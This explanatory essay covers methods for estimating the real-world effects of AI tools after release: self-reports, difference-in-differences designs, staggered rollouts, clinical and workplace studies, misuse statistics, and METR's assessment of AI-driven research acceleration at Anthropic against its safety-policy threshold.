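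A trial should report at least one measure of quality alongside its primary measure. If researchers measure time, they should keep the tasks and the standard for finishing them fixed. In METR's follow-up, some developers said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they could use AI, so even the time per task was not always comparable with and without AI.

### Why workers misjudge the time they save

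Asking workers how much time AI saves them is much cheaper than running a trial, but they have to guess how long the same work would have taken without it. The developers in METR's trial were reasonably good at predicting which tasks would take longest, with a correlation of about 0.6 between predicted and actual times, both with and without AI. Yet they were wrong about whether AI would make them faster or slower, and they were still wrong after weeks of using it.

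Self-reports of time saved can also be right on average but unreliable for individuals. *Subjective and Objective Impacts of Ambulatory AI Scribes* (2026) compared survey answers with computer logs for doctors who had chosen to adopt a scribe. In the survey, 86.5% said it had reduced the time they spent on notes. In the logs, average time on notes fell from 22.2 to 17.3 minutes per hour of scheduled appointments, although there was no control group to show how much of this the scribe had caused. But a doctor's answer was a poor guide to that doctor's own saving. Doctors whose time had not changed had a 31% chance of reporting a significant decrease, compared with 43% for those who had saved 20 minutes per scheduled hour.

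Some gaps between surveys and logs are smaller than they look. In another pilot, *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, most doctors reported saving hours each week, while the logs showed an average saving of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or more than an hour over five days. The logs also covered only the heaviest users, and the survey was about work outside clinic hours.

Researchers can't fix these errors by applying a standard discount to everyone's answers. METR's developers got the direction of the effect wrong, but the doctors' answers agreed with the average change in the logs. A discount based on one group could worsen the estimate for the other.

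One likely cause is that people mistake easier work for faster work. Some of METR's developers said that using AI took less effort, and most kept using Cursor after the study. In the randomised trial of scribes, doctors with DAX Copilot reported a lower workload than the control group, even though it saved them no detectable time on notes. These doctors knew they had an AI, so their expectations may have influenced their answers. But if the work did feel easier, that is a benefit in itself, and the doctors' reports are the most direct way to measure it.

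## Evaluating effects after release with a comparison group

Researchers can rarely withhold a released AI system from a control group, because almost anyone who wants it can get it, and METR's follow-up trial showed that many people won't give it up for a study. But access is often uneven for a while, because some people get a system later than others, lose it for a few days or never hear of it. Researchers can compare these people with everyone else, provided that the reason for the difference in access has little to do with how well they would have done anyway.

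### Where comparison groups remain

Companies often release a product in stages because they lack the servers, trainers or money to serve everyone at once. A researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues called these phased rollouts an underused opportunity, since a company that has to stagger access anyway can help researchers at little extra cost. A rollout is most informative when the order depends on something like server capacity. If the most eager customers go first, they may differ from the rest in ways that also affect their results. Choosing the order at random avoids this, and everyone still gets the product eventually.

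If everyone already has access, researchers can randomise encouragement instead. Suppose a company sends reminders about its AI to a random half of its users. Afterwards, 30% of the reminded group and 20% of the others use the AI, and the reminded group's output is 0.5% higher. Dividing 0.5% by the 10-point difference in use gives a complier effect of 5%, if the reminder affects output only by getting people to use the AI. But with a 10-point difference in use, the study needs $1/0.1^2 = 100$ times as many people as a trial in which everyone does as assigned.

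Eligibility rules also create comparison groups, as Kentucky's did for defendants who scored just below and just above the line for lenient advice. If an employer gives an AI only to staff with under two years' service, researchers can compare people just short of two years with people just past it. The result applies only to staff near the two-year line, and it is wrong if something else, such as a pay rise, also starts at two years.

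Outages take an AI away without warning. *Generative AI at Work*, a study of customer support agents by Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, found that agents were still more productive during outages than before they first had the AI, apparently because they had learned from its suggestions. An outage therefore shows only what the AI adds for people who have already learned from it, which may be much less than its total effect.

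A ban in one country allows a comparison with others. Italy banned ChatGPT on 31 March 2023 over data privacy, and OpenAI cut off users there. *Beyond Code* (2025) compares the weekly activity of software developers in Italy with that of developers in France and Portugal before, during and after the ban. But *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) points out that GitHub Copilot remained available in Italy, so the comparison measures the loss of ChatGPT, not of all AI. Developers could also use a VPN to get around the ban, so its effect is probably smaller than the effect of losing ChatGPT entirely.

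### Difference-in-differences

Most of these studies use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how much two groups changed. Suppose an insurance company gives an AI to one of its two offices in July. The table shows the average number of claims each worker handles per day.

| | Before July | After July | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office with AI from July | 20 | 26 | +6 |
| Office without AI | 16 | 19 | +3 |
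| Difference between offices | 4 | 7 | +3 |

Comparing the offices after July suggests that the AI adds seven claims a day, but the first office was already four ahead. Comparing the first office with its own past suggests six, but the other office improved by three without the AI. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second office's change from the first's:

$$(26 - 20) - (19 - 16) = 3.$$

This is right only if the first office would also have improved by three claims without the AI. Economists call this assumption parallel trends. In the notation of potential outcomes, with $A$ for the office that gets the AI and $B$ for the other,

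$$E[Y_{A,\text{after}}(0) - Y_{A,\text{before}}(0)] = E[Y_{B,\text{after}}(0) - Y_{B,\text{before}}(0)].$$

The offices may start at different levels, but the method assumes that they would have followed the same trend without the AI. The estimate also depends on whether "the same trend" means the same number of claims or the same percentage. The second office improved by about 19%. If the first would also have improved by that percentage without the AI, it would have reached 23.75 claims, and the effect is 2.25 claims instead of three.

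Nobody can observe how the first office would have performed after July without the AI. *Valid Inference when Testing Violations of Parallel Trends for Difference-in-Differences* (2025) therefore describes the assumption as untestable when all users adopt at once, and as partly testable in some cases when they adopt at different times. But researchers can check whether the groups were changing at the same rate beforehand. If the first office had gained two claims in the previous half-year and the second had gained one, the gap was already growing by one claim per half-year. If the gap would have kept growing at that rate without the AI, the AI's effect is two claims rather than three.

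Groups may not be comparable even when a study detects no difference in their trends before release. *Investigating Impacts of Health Policies Using Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2023) examined how an online consultation system affected antibiotic prescribing. The study detected no divergence between late adopters and the comparison group in the year before the late adopters got the system. But when the researchers allowed the small difference in earlier trends to continue in a straight line, the estimated effect was no longer statistically significant in any period.

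Another check uses an outcome that the AI can't affect. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), a study of Italy's ChatGPT ban, distinguishes software releases, which need working code, from GitHub activities that ChatGPT doesn't help with. If both had fallen in Italy but not elsewhere, the cause would probably be something other than the loss of ChatGPT.

### Early adopters and staggered dates

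Difference-in-differences removes fixed differences between early adopters and other people, but not differences in how fast they are improving. Ambitious workers may adopt AI early, and they would have improved faster than their colleagues even without it. A temporary dip before adoption can also bias the estimate. If a team that usually handles 20 claims a day has a bad month at 17, gets the AI and returns to 20, the estimated effect may include a recovery that would have happened anyway.

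Staggered dates cause a less obvious problem. In the invented example below, the AI helps both offices, and its effect grows as people learn to use it.

| Claims per day | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early office | 10, no AI | 12, with AI | 16, with AI |
| Late office | 10, no AI | 10, no AI | 12, with AI |

In month 3 the late office gains two claims from getting the AI, while the early office gains four from using it better. Using the early office as the comparison group gives $2 - 4 = -2$, so the AI appears to do harm. Standard regressions can include such comparisons without the researcher noticing. Newer methods avoid this by comparing people who have just got the AI only with people who don't have it yet, which is impossible once everyone has it.

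Randomizing adoption dates removes the bias that arises when participants choose who adopts first. Athey and Imbens (2018), in *Design-based Analysis in Difference-In-Differences Settings with Staggered Adoption*, proved that if adoption dates are random, the standard calculation is unbiased for a particular weighted average of the effects. A decision-maker may need a different average, for example if this one gives little weight to the long-term effect.

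### Customer support agents

The rollout that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied took place mainly in late 2020 and early 2021. The AI, built on OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies while agents chatted with customers. Agents needed a three-hour training session before using it. Only two trainers ran the sessions, and the company had a limited budget for access. Managers tried to send members of the same team to different sessions so that customers wouldn't have to wait. In an average team, 5% of agents had the AI in October 2020 and 70% had it in January 2021.

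The estimated gain depends heavily on the comparison.

| Comparison | Extra issues resolved per hour |
|---|---|
| Agents with AI (2.5) and agents who never got it (1.7) | 0.8 |
| Agents after getting AI (2.5) and before (2.0) | 0.5 |
| Adjusting for month and location | 0.47 |
| Also adjusting for each agent's usual level and experience | 0.30 |

The last figure is the 15% gain mentioned in the previous section. However, managers chose which agents got access first and may have favoured those who were improving. To check this, the researchers replaced each agent's start date with the date the first person on the team got access. The effects on chat length and chats per hour hardly changed, but the gain in resolved issues rose to 0.55 per hour. The AI almost certainly helped, but the size of the gain is less certain than the single 15% figure suggests.

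The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 agents, which gave similar results. But the researchers had no data on which agents were in the pilot's control group, so they compared the agents who got the AI with all the agents without it. This comparison loses much of the benefit of random assignment.

### Pay and hours in Denmark

The customer support data did not include wages. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records of their earnings and hours. The workers were in 11 occupations that chatbots are likely to affect, such as software development, teaching and accounting. The records run to December 2024, two years after ChatGPT's release.

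Chatbot users earned more than similar non-users, by about 9% if their employer encouraged chatbots and 4% if not. But they already earned more before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. Humlum and Vestergaard compared how the two groups' earnings and hours changed after that date. They found no effect on either and ruled out average effects larger than 2%. The result was the same for daily users and for people who said they saved more than an hour a day. An earlier version of the study, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), ruled out effects larger than 1%.

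Users' earnings were already growing slightly faster before ChatGPT's release, so the main estimate subtracts that trend. This is sensible, but the researchers estimated the trend over the whole period, including the two years after the release, so subtracting it could also remove part of an effect that built up slowly. Their month-by-month estimates, which don't subtract the trend, rule out only changes larger than 3%.

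A more basic limitation is that the method can't detect an effect that users and non-users share. If chatbots lowered every accountant's pay by 5%, the comparison would show no effect. Economists call this the missing intercept. Humlum and Vestergaard argue that any shared effect was small, because the 11 occupations accounted for a steady 20% of all hours and earnings in Denmark, and 99.5% of non-users said chatbots hadn't affected their pay. The steady share is more convincing than the survey answers, since a worker can't easily tell why a pay rise was smaller than it might have been.

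However, by December 2024 chatbot users were more likely to have moved into a new occupation, often a better-paid one. AI may have made the moves possible, but people who have just started an unfamiliar job also have more reason to ask a chatbot for help. The survey asked about chatbot use in late 2024, after many of the moves, so it can't easily separate these explanations.

The study is good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 had little average effect on their Danish users' earnings. It doesn't cover the AI agents that came later.

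### How a gain on a task disappears

A large time saving on one task can reduce total working time only slightly. Suppose AI cuts the time for writing emails by 30%, emails take up 15% of working hours and half the staff use the AI. Average working time then falls by $0.30 \times 0.15 \times 0.50$, or about 2%. In the 2025 version of the Danish study, users saved an average of 3% of their time. If employers had passed on a third of that saving as higher pay, earnings would have risen by 1%, too small an increase for the 2026 estimates to rule out.

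Recorded hours may not change if people fill the time they save with other work. In the Danish survey, 85% of users said they did this, while fewer than 10% took more breaks. Their employers may have benefited from the extra work, but records of hours and pay wouldn't show it.

AI can also improve workers' performance without improving outcomes for the people they serve. At Alibaba, Ni and colleagues found that agents with AI earned higher ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem. This can also happen in medicine, because most patients in ordinary clinics recover whatever the clinician does.

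### AI Consult in Nairobi

Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, used a phased rollout to test AI Consult, a tool that ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o and checked each patient's record as the clinician filled it in. It showed a green mark if it found no problem, a yellow bell for moderate concerns and a red pop-up for serious ones. From January to April 2025, Penda gave the tool to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared clinicians who had the tool with those who didn't over nearly 40,000 visits.

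For clinicians without access, the tool ran in "shadow mode", which recorded the alerts they would have seen but didn't display them. After a month, Penda could therefore see that clinicians with the tool were leaving almost as many red alerts unresolved as those without it. Penda then coached clinicians and told them how they ranked against their peers, and they began to act on more alerts. The results therefore show the combined effect of the tool, the coaching and the peer rankings.

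Independent doctors reviewed 5,666 of the visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. They found 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. But the doctors saw only the written records, and an alert that reminds a clinician to write down a symptom could improve the record without improving the patient's care. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of patients in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group, a difference that could be due to chance. OpenAI funded the study and helped analyse it.

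*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial that followed almost immediately. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients of 103 Penda clinicians between April and July 2025. The main outcome, treatment failure within 14 days as judged by experts, occurred in 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had AI Consult and 2.0% of the others.

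After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the raw result, which can happen because the two groups were spread unevenly across clinics. One clinic supplied 23% of the AI group's patients but only 9% of the other group's. Because the direction depends on the adjustment, the adjusted estimate is weak evidence of a benefit.

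As in the earlier study, experts rated the AI group's diagnoses, treatment plans and notes more highly. Agweyu and colleagues also had experts review 1,000 red alerts, and they judged 92% safe and appropriate, or mostly so. Clinicians fully followed the advice in only 20% of these cases and ignored it in 23%. The comparison group may have benefited from the tool too, because clinicians from both groups worked in the same clinics and some of the comparison group had probably already learned from an earlier version of AI Consult, which Penda introduced in February 2024.

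Even a real improvement in care would have been hard to detect in patients' health. Suppose 2% of patients have a treatment failure, clinicians' errors cause a quarter of those failures, and the tool prevents 13% of the errors. The failure rate then falls from 2% to 1.935%. A trial would need more than 700,000 patients per group to detect that drop with 80% power.

Rare harms are even harder to measure. University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* says the tool was safe. The trial recorded six deaths and 27 hospital admissions, and reviewers attributed none of them to the tool. But Agweyu and colleagues warn that this doesn't show the groups were equally safe, and report that detecting modest differences in such events could take more than 100,000 patients.

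### Misuse after release

After releasing a model, a developer or government could look for signs of misuse in data on reported incidents, exploited software flaws, or fraud losses. These data all depend on someone noticing and reporting the harm. If 1,000 people a year fall for a scam and publicity about AI raises the share who report it from 10% to 20%, reports double although the number of victims hasn't changed. A new law that requires companies to report incidents can also increase reports without any increase in harm.

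It is also hard to find people whom misuse can't reach. A ban on a model in one country doesn't protect its residents from fraudsters abroad. Researchers could instead compare types of crime, such as impersonation fraud, which AI can help with, and theft of bank cards from the post, which it mostly can't. Suppose annual losses from each start at £100 million and would have risen to £130 million without AI. AI adds £20 million of impersonation fraud and leads some card thieves to switch to impersonation, which moves another £10 million of losses from card theft to fraud. Losses are then £160 million from impersonation fraud and £120 million from card theft. Difference-in-differences gives an effect of £40 million, twice what AI actually added to total losses.

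Counts of software flaws are hard to interpret too. Suppose organisations record 50,000 flaws in the year before the release of a model that is good at finding them, and 100,000 in the year after. Attackers exploit 1.4% of the recorded flaws in each year.

A steady share may sound reassuring, but 1.4% of a list twice as long is twice as many exploited flaws, 1,400 instead of 700. At least two explanations fit:

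- AI helps only the people who look for flaws in order to fix them. Each published flaw also tells attackers where to look, and they exploit the same share of a longer list.
- AI helps both sides. Defenders find 50,000 extra flaws that nobody bothers to attack, while attackers exploit 1,400 of the other 50,000 instead of 700.

We can't tell from the figures which of these explanations is right, because nobody knows how many flaws attackers would have exploited in the second year without the model. The figures also don't measure how much damage the attacks did, since a flaw counts once whether it affects one company or thousands. Attackers have had little time to use the most recent flaws, so the share for the second year may still rise. A longer list isn't bad in itself, because the flaws were in the software before anyone recorded them, and they can't be fixed until someone finds them.

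For a rare disaster, there may be no outcomes to compare. Suppose AI raises the chance of a biological attack from 1% a year to 3%. The chance of five years without an attack falls only from 95% to 86%, so after five years without one, we would still know almost nothing about whether the risk had tripled. Evidence about such risks has to come from earlier steps, such as trials of what people can do with a model or records of what they try to do with it.

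### What to arrange before release

An evaluation after release is possible only if someone plans for it beforehand. Suppose a company intends to introduce a medical assistant in 40 hospitals, two per week. It can randomize the order with little extra effort. After ten weeks, 20 hospitals have the assistant and the other 20 serve as the comparison group. After 20 weeks every hospital has it and no comparison group remains, so the company has to choose outcomes that appear quickly, delay the release to the second half of the hospitals, or keep handling some cases without AI.

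The developer or its customers also need to measure outcomes for several months before release, so that researchers can check whether the groups' outcomes were already diverging. They should record who got access, when they got it, and which version each person used. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers attach an identifier to every version of a model and its settings, and give researchers access to older versions in a secure setting. A shadow mode like Penda's can record what the AI would have advised people who don't have it yet. Researchers also need permission to link these records to outcome data held elsewhere, as Denmark's statistics office allowed for earnings.

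A regulator could require a developer that stages a release to give access in random order and to state in advance which outcomes would lead it to slow or stop the rollout. Independent researchers should hold the assignment list and have the right to publish the result. Where security prevents full publication, they could give regulators the details and publish a summary.

Misuse has to be recorded separately. A regulator could pay for an annual survey of fraud victims that keeps the same questions, so that publicity has less influence on the count. It could also have investigators examine a fixed number of randomly chosen cyberattacks each month for signs of AI use, starting before the release. To test a safeguard, a developer could apply a stricter version to a random share of accounts and have reviewers judge samples of activity from both groups without knowing which accounts have the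 stricter version. This would measure attempted misuse on the developer's own service, but not what people do after they move to another model.

A developer that plans to publish a model's weights has to collect this evidence during an earlier period of restricted access, because once people can download the model, the developer can't stagger access or see how they use it.

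## Estimating speed-ups without a control group

Most programmers and AI researchers now use AI all day, so researchers measuring its effect often have nobody to compare them with and must estimate what the same people would have done without AI. They can ask those people, have a language model judge from records of the work, or infer it from how much people produce. They can also compare a company's rate of progress with its past rate, as METR did at Anthropic in 2026.

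### Asking workers

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, mostly engineers, researchers and academics. The median respondent said AI made their work 3 times as fast. Three questions about the value of their work gave lower medians, between 1.4 and 2 times. For one of these, respondents estimated how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would have to hire to replace them.

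Even the lower figures may be too high. Respondents remembered a gain of 1.3 times in March 2025, but around that time METR's first trial found that AI slowed down a different group of developers, who believed it was helping. Seven respondents reported gains of 10 times or more on at least two of the value questions. METR could look at public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated the gain. The sample may also favour enthusiasts, since only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff gave the lowest answers of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

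Anthropic also surveys its own employees. In March 2026, their median estimate was that AI had multiplied their output by four, according to Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and say how long employees had spent answering it. Without the wording, readers can't tell whether employees meant speed or value. METR recommends asking about value, and surveying managers or productivity researchers rather than the people doing the work.

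### Judging from transcripts

In a separate study, METR used 5,305 transcripts of Claude Code sessions by seven of its staff from January 2026. It measured the time they spent by adding up the ten-minute periods in which they typed at least one message. A language model then read a summary of each session and estimated how long an experienced engineer would have needed to produce the successful parts by hand. Dividing the estimated time by the actual time gave a time-savings factor of about 1.5 to 13, depending on the person.

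METR treats these figures as a soft upper bound on the real gain, for several reasons:

- Staff used AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. In a sample of eight pull requests from one person, such work made up about 47% of the estimated time without AI. If it was worth nothing, a tenfold saving would shrink to 5.3.
- The language model tended to estimate longer times than people did. METR could check it against only 34 human estimates, and it was typically off by a factor of two or three.
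- Transcripts leave out the rest of the day. Someone who codes four times as fast for four hours and then spends four hours in meetings gets 20 hours of work done in eight, a gain of 2.5 times.

The count of actual hours also misses any ten-minute period in which someone only read code or thought about it, so the saving looks even larger.

Anthropic researchers Alex Tamkin and Peter McCrory had earlier used a similar method on conversations with Claude and estimated that AI could add 1.8 percentage points a year to US labour productivity growth over the next decade. METR objects to such estimates because people bring AI the tasks it does well, including some they would not otherwise do. Suppose conversations about writing reports show a time saving of 80%, but people bring only half their reports to the AI. The saving across all reports is then 40%, and it is lower still if some of the AI-assisted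 reports were not worth writing.

### Working backwards from merged code

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors each merged 8 times as many lines of code per day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa calculated what this would mean for their research if a line of code were still worth as much as before. In the simplest version of the model, a researcher's output $Y$ depends on the amount of code $q_n$ and the amount of everything else $q_o$, such as planning and writing:

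$$Y = q_n^{\beta}\, q_o^{1-\beta}.$$

Here $\beta$ is the share of time that researchers spent on coding before AI. If code rises by a factor of $M$ and everything else stays the same, research output rises by

$$U = M^{\beta}.$$

With $M = 8$ and $\beta = 0.5$, the uplift $U$ is about 2.8.

This version assumes that researchers still spend half their time coding. Kwa also tried versions in which they shift their time to where it is most useful. If AI makes coding 23 times as fast but people spend only 17% of their time on it, they produce 8 times as much code and have more time for everything else. If AI makes coding 4.2 times as fast, they would have to spend 95% of their time on it to produce the same amount. The uplift is 2.75 in one case and 3.07 in the other, so it barely depends on how people rearrange their time.

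The uplift depends much more on $\beta$, which is a guess. If researchers used to spend 30% of their time coding, the uplift is 1.9, and if they spent 70%, it is 4.3.

The assumption about the value of each line is also doubtful. In METR's first trial, developers wrote more code per task when they could use AI, very roughly 1.8 times as much by Kwa's estimate. If the same is true at Anthropic, the eightfold rise shrinks to about 4.4-fold, and the simple formula gives an uplift of 2.1. Some of the extra code may also be barely useful, and researchers may code more because they enjoy it. But the model leaves out any help AI gives with work other than coding. Kwa's central estimate, after weighing all this, is an uplift of about 2.5.

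Others at METR disagree with the assumptions and the conclusion. One commenter on Kwa's post said AI let them test more product ideas, but they found good ones only about as often as before. *My picture of the present in AI*, written in spring 2026, put the speed-up in research engineering at Anthropic and OpenAI at only about 1.6 times. Anthropic could narrow the disagreement by having engineers compare old and new code without knowing which is which, and judge how much each piece contributed to a project.

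### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

None of these methods shows how much faster Anthropic's models are improving. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) attempts to estimate this directly. From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked with the company's internal data. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and figures on computing power, headcount and AI use, and they held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They did not request or receive access to the unreleased models themselves.

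METR took no payment from Anthropic, though it accepted free use of the company's models. It controlled its own methods and conclusions, but Anthropic could decline requests for data and redact anything that was not public. METR could share its main conclusions and say where a redaction mattered. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the evidence could help other developers go faster.

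*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check. The commercial reason for them is plausible, since a list of what speeds up AI research would be valuable to a competitor. Outsiders can check METR's analysis of benchmark scores, but because of the redactions they have to take much of the rest on trust.

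### The break in the trend

The public part of the case rests on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. A simple way to measure a change of pace is to fit two straight lines that meet at a break. If $C(t)$ is the best model's score at time $t$ and the break comes at $t_0$, then

$$C(t) = a + bt + c\,\max(0,\ t - t_0).$$

The score rises by $b$ points a year before the break and $b + c$ after it, so the new pace is $(b+c)/b$ times the old one. METR compares the period since October 2025 with the period from March 2024 to October 2025. Scores have recently risen by about 29 points a year, 1.9 times the earlier rate, which implies an earlier rate of about 15 points a year.

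That ratio is sensitive to choices that the data cannot settle.

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's main analysis | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| An earlier estimate, before the newest internal models | About 1.7 times |
| Other ways of analysing the same benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, but 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

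The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models or the assumption about how difficulty varies across tasks. METR said that most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. METR suggested that the figure with all developers' models may be lower because Anthropic's earlier figures were too low, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models are.

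The estimated speed-up depends as much on the earlier pace of progress as on the recent one. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025. If its normal pace was 18 points a year rather than 15, its recent progress would be only 1.6 times as fast as normal.

A one-off jump can also look like a lasting change in pace. dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the first Mythos model, followed by a pace 1.63 times the earlier one, fitted quite well. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that with released models alone, one could argue that Mythos was a one-off jump and the pace had otherwise stayed the same, but the later unreleased models make that hard to maintain.

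Most of the METR team concluded, relying partly on non-public evidence, that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks. Some acceleration seems very likely, but whether the speed-up factor is closer to 1.4 or 2 is much less certain. Benchmarks also provide little evidence about open-ended work where success is hard to grade.

### Why a faster trend does not identify the cause

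To find out how much of the acceleration is due to AI, we would need to know how fast Anthropic would have progressed without better AI tools. The trend before October 2025 is a poor estimate of this, because other things also changed.

One of them may have been the way Anthropic trains its models. After METR's report came out, the blogger nostalgebraist noted in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the pace of OpenAI's progress had roughly doubled in 2024, when it began training models to reason at length before answering. Epoch AI also found an acceleration in several measures around the arrival of reasoning models. Coding agents were too weak at the time to explain the acceleration. Anthropic had no such acceleration in 2024, so the one it had in late 2025 could be the same improvement arriving later.

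This is a serious alternative because it shows a doubling can happen with little help from AI. It fits METR's view that other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic had also attributed the leap in Mythos Preview's capabilities to human research. The disagreement is about why progress was still fast a year later, when the company's AI tools were much stronger.

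METR confidently ruled out faster growth in the computing power used to train models. It also looked at headcount, and one researcher at Anthropic said hiring was probably the biggest cause of the speed-up. The published account gives outsiders too little information to calculate how much hiring contributed.

Researchers also need computing power for the experiments that test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy more of it, and that allowing for this cuts AI's share of the acceleration to below half. The argument uses a model in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

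$$(\text{research labour})^{0.55} \times (\text{computing power for research})^{0.45}.$$

Suppose labour and computing power both reach twice the level that their earlier growth would have produced. The pace then doubles, and on a logarithmic scale labour contributes 55% of the change and computing power 45%. If hiring accounts for a 1.2-fold rise in labour and AI for the rest of labour's rise, AI contributes only about 40% of the change in pace.

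But if Anthropic bought the extra computing power because AI had made its researchers more productive, the purchase is part of AI's total effect. Tadepalli's smaller share measures how much faster progress would be if AI improved but computing power for research did not, which matters to a government considering limits on computing power. The larger share is more relevant for judging how much AI is accelerating AI research overall, provided that AI was the reason for the purchase.

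### How METR arrived at 80%

METR estimated that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, a subjective judgement that it called substantially uncertain. METR drew on interviews and redacted evidence. One researcher said that people used to skip experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI they now tried many more. Anthropic's staff disagreed on how much of the speed-up came from AI.

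If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without the improvement in AI, Anthropic would be progressing at 1.2 times its earlier pace. AI would then have raised the pace by a factor of $2/1.2$, or about 1.7. If AI accounted for 50% of the increase, the factor would be about 1.3.

In informal polls in October, Anthropic employees estimated, on average, that the best internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. A faster researcher still has to wait for training runs, and more experiments don't necessarily produce more discoveries.

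Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, takes the figure more seriously. Cotra, who works at METR but did not work on the assessment, estimates how much faster researchers must have become to cause the doubling. Software is only one source of progress, so software improvements would have to come perhaps 2 to 3 times as fast. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, labour has to rise by the square of that, or 4 to 9 times. Ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, which brings the estimate to about 10 times, close to the employees' answer.

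The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the calculation assumes that AI caused the doubling. If AI contributed less to overall progress, the required speed-up would be much smaller. In the model that Tadepalli uses, Kwa's estimate of 2.5 for the second quarter would multiply the pace of software progress by only about 1.7. The tools improved between then and October, so both estimates could be right, but only if researchers' uplift rose very quickly.

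### Anthropic's threshold of a doubling

These estimates matter because Anthropic's safety policy contains a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra summarises the July 2026 version, Anthropic meets it when two conditions hold:

- The company observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research.
- The increase is plausibly attributable to AI automating research, rather than to more computing power or other inputs.

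METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before, in its review of the company's February 2026 risk report. METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey that was too small and too coarse, and its summary counted one missing answer as a "no". METR also objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked the danger of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research. It accepted the conclusion partly because its own tests and the lack of public reports to the contrary suggested that Opus 4.6 could not automate research in key fields.

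By August, Anthropic was stating in its risk report that AI made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). According to Brinsa, the private version of the report was less definite. Its central estimate was a speed-up just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though a speed-up above 2 also seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

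In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold. These findings are compatible because a warning threshold is supposed to be crossed before the danger arrives.

In early November, Anthropic told investors in its filing for a stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra argued that METR's findings showed Anthropic had already met it. In an amended filing on 10 November, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than what it had observed from current ones.

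Anthropic has a reasonable case for that distinction. METR's figure of about 2 compares the pace of progress with the average from March 2024 to October 2025, while the policy compares it with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. If that earlier rate was higher than METR's average, progress has not yet doubled by the policy's measure. And if AI itself has to cause a full doubling, a twofold acceleration that is 80% due to AI does not meet the threshold.

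The case that Anthropic had already met the threshold is at least as strong, because the policy requires only that AI be a plausible cause and also counts expected progress. A company that considers a factor above 2 plausible should say so publicly, because a warning threshold is of little use if outsiders learn only months later that the company may have crossed it.

### Evidence that would separate the explanations

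More benchmark scores alone will not show why Anthropic's progress doubled. If better training methods gave it a single boost, we would expect progress to continue at a new steady pace. But progress could also be steady if AI kept speeding up researchers while new ideas became harder to find. Comparing companies would help somewhat. If a developer with weak internal AI tools adopted the same training methods and its progress also doubled, the tools would seem less important. However, companies differ in many other ways, and they may adopt new methods and better tools at the same time.

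A better test would be to choose some teams at random and, for a few weeks, limit them to the models that Anthropic had in October 2025. Older models are a better comparison than no AI because the question is why progress has sped up since then. Using them would also avoid some of the difficulties of taking AI away from people who depend on it. Before each period, the company would set the research questions and the standard for answering them, and reviewers would judge the results without knowing which models a team had used.

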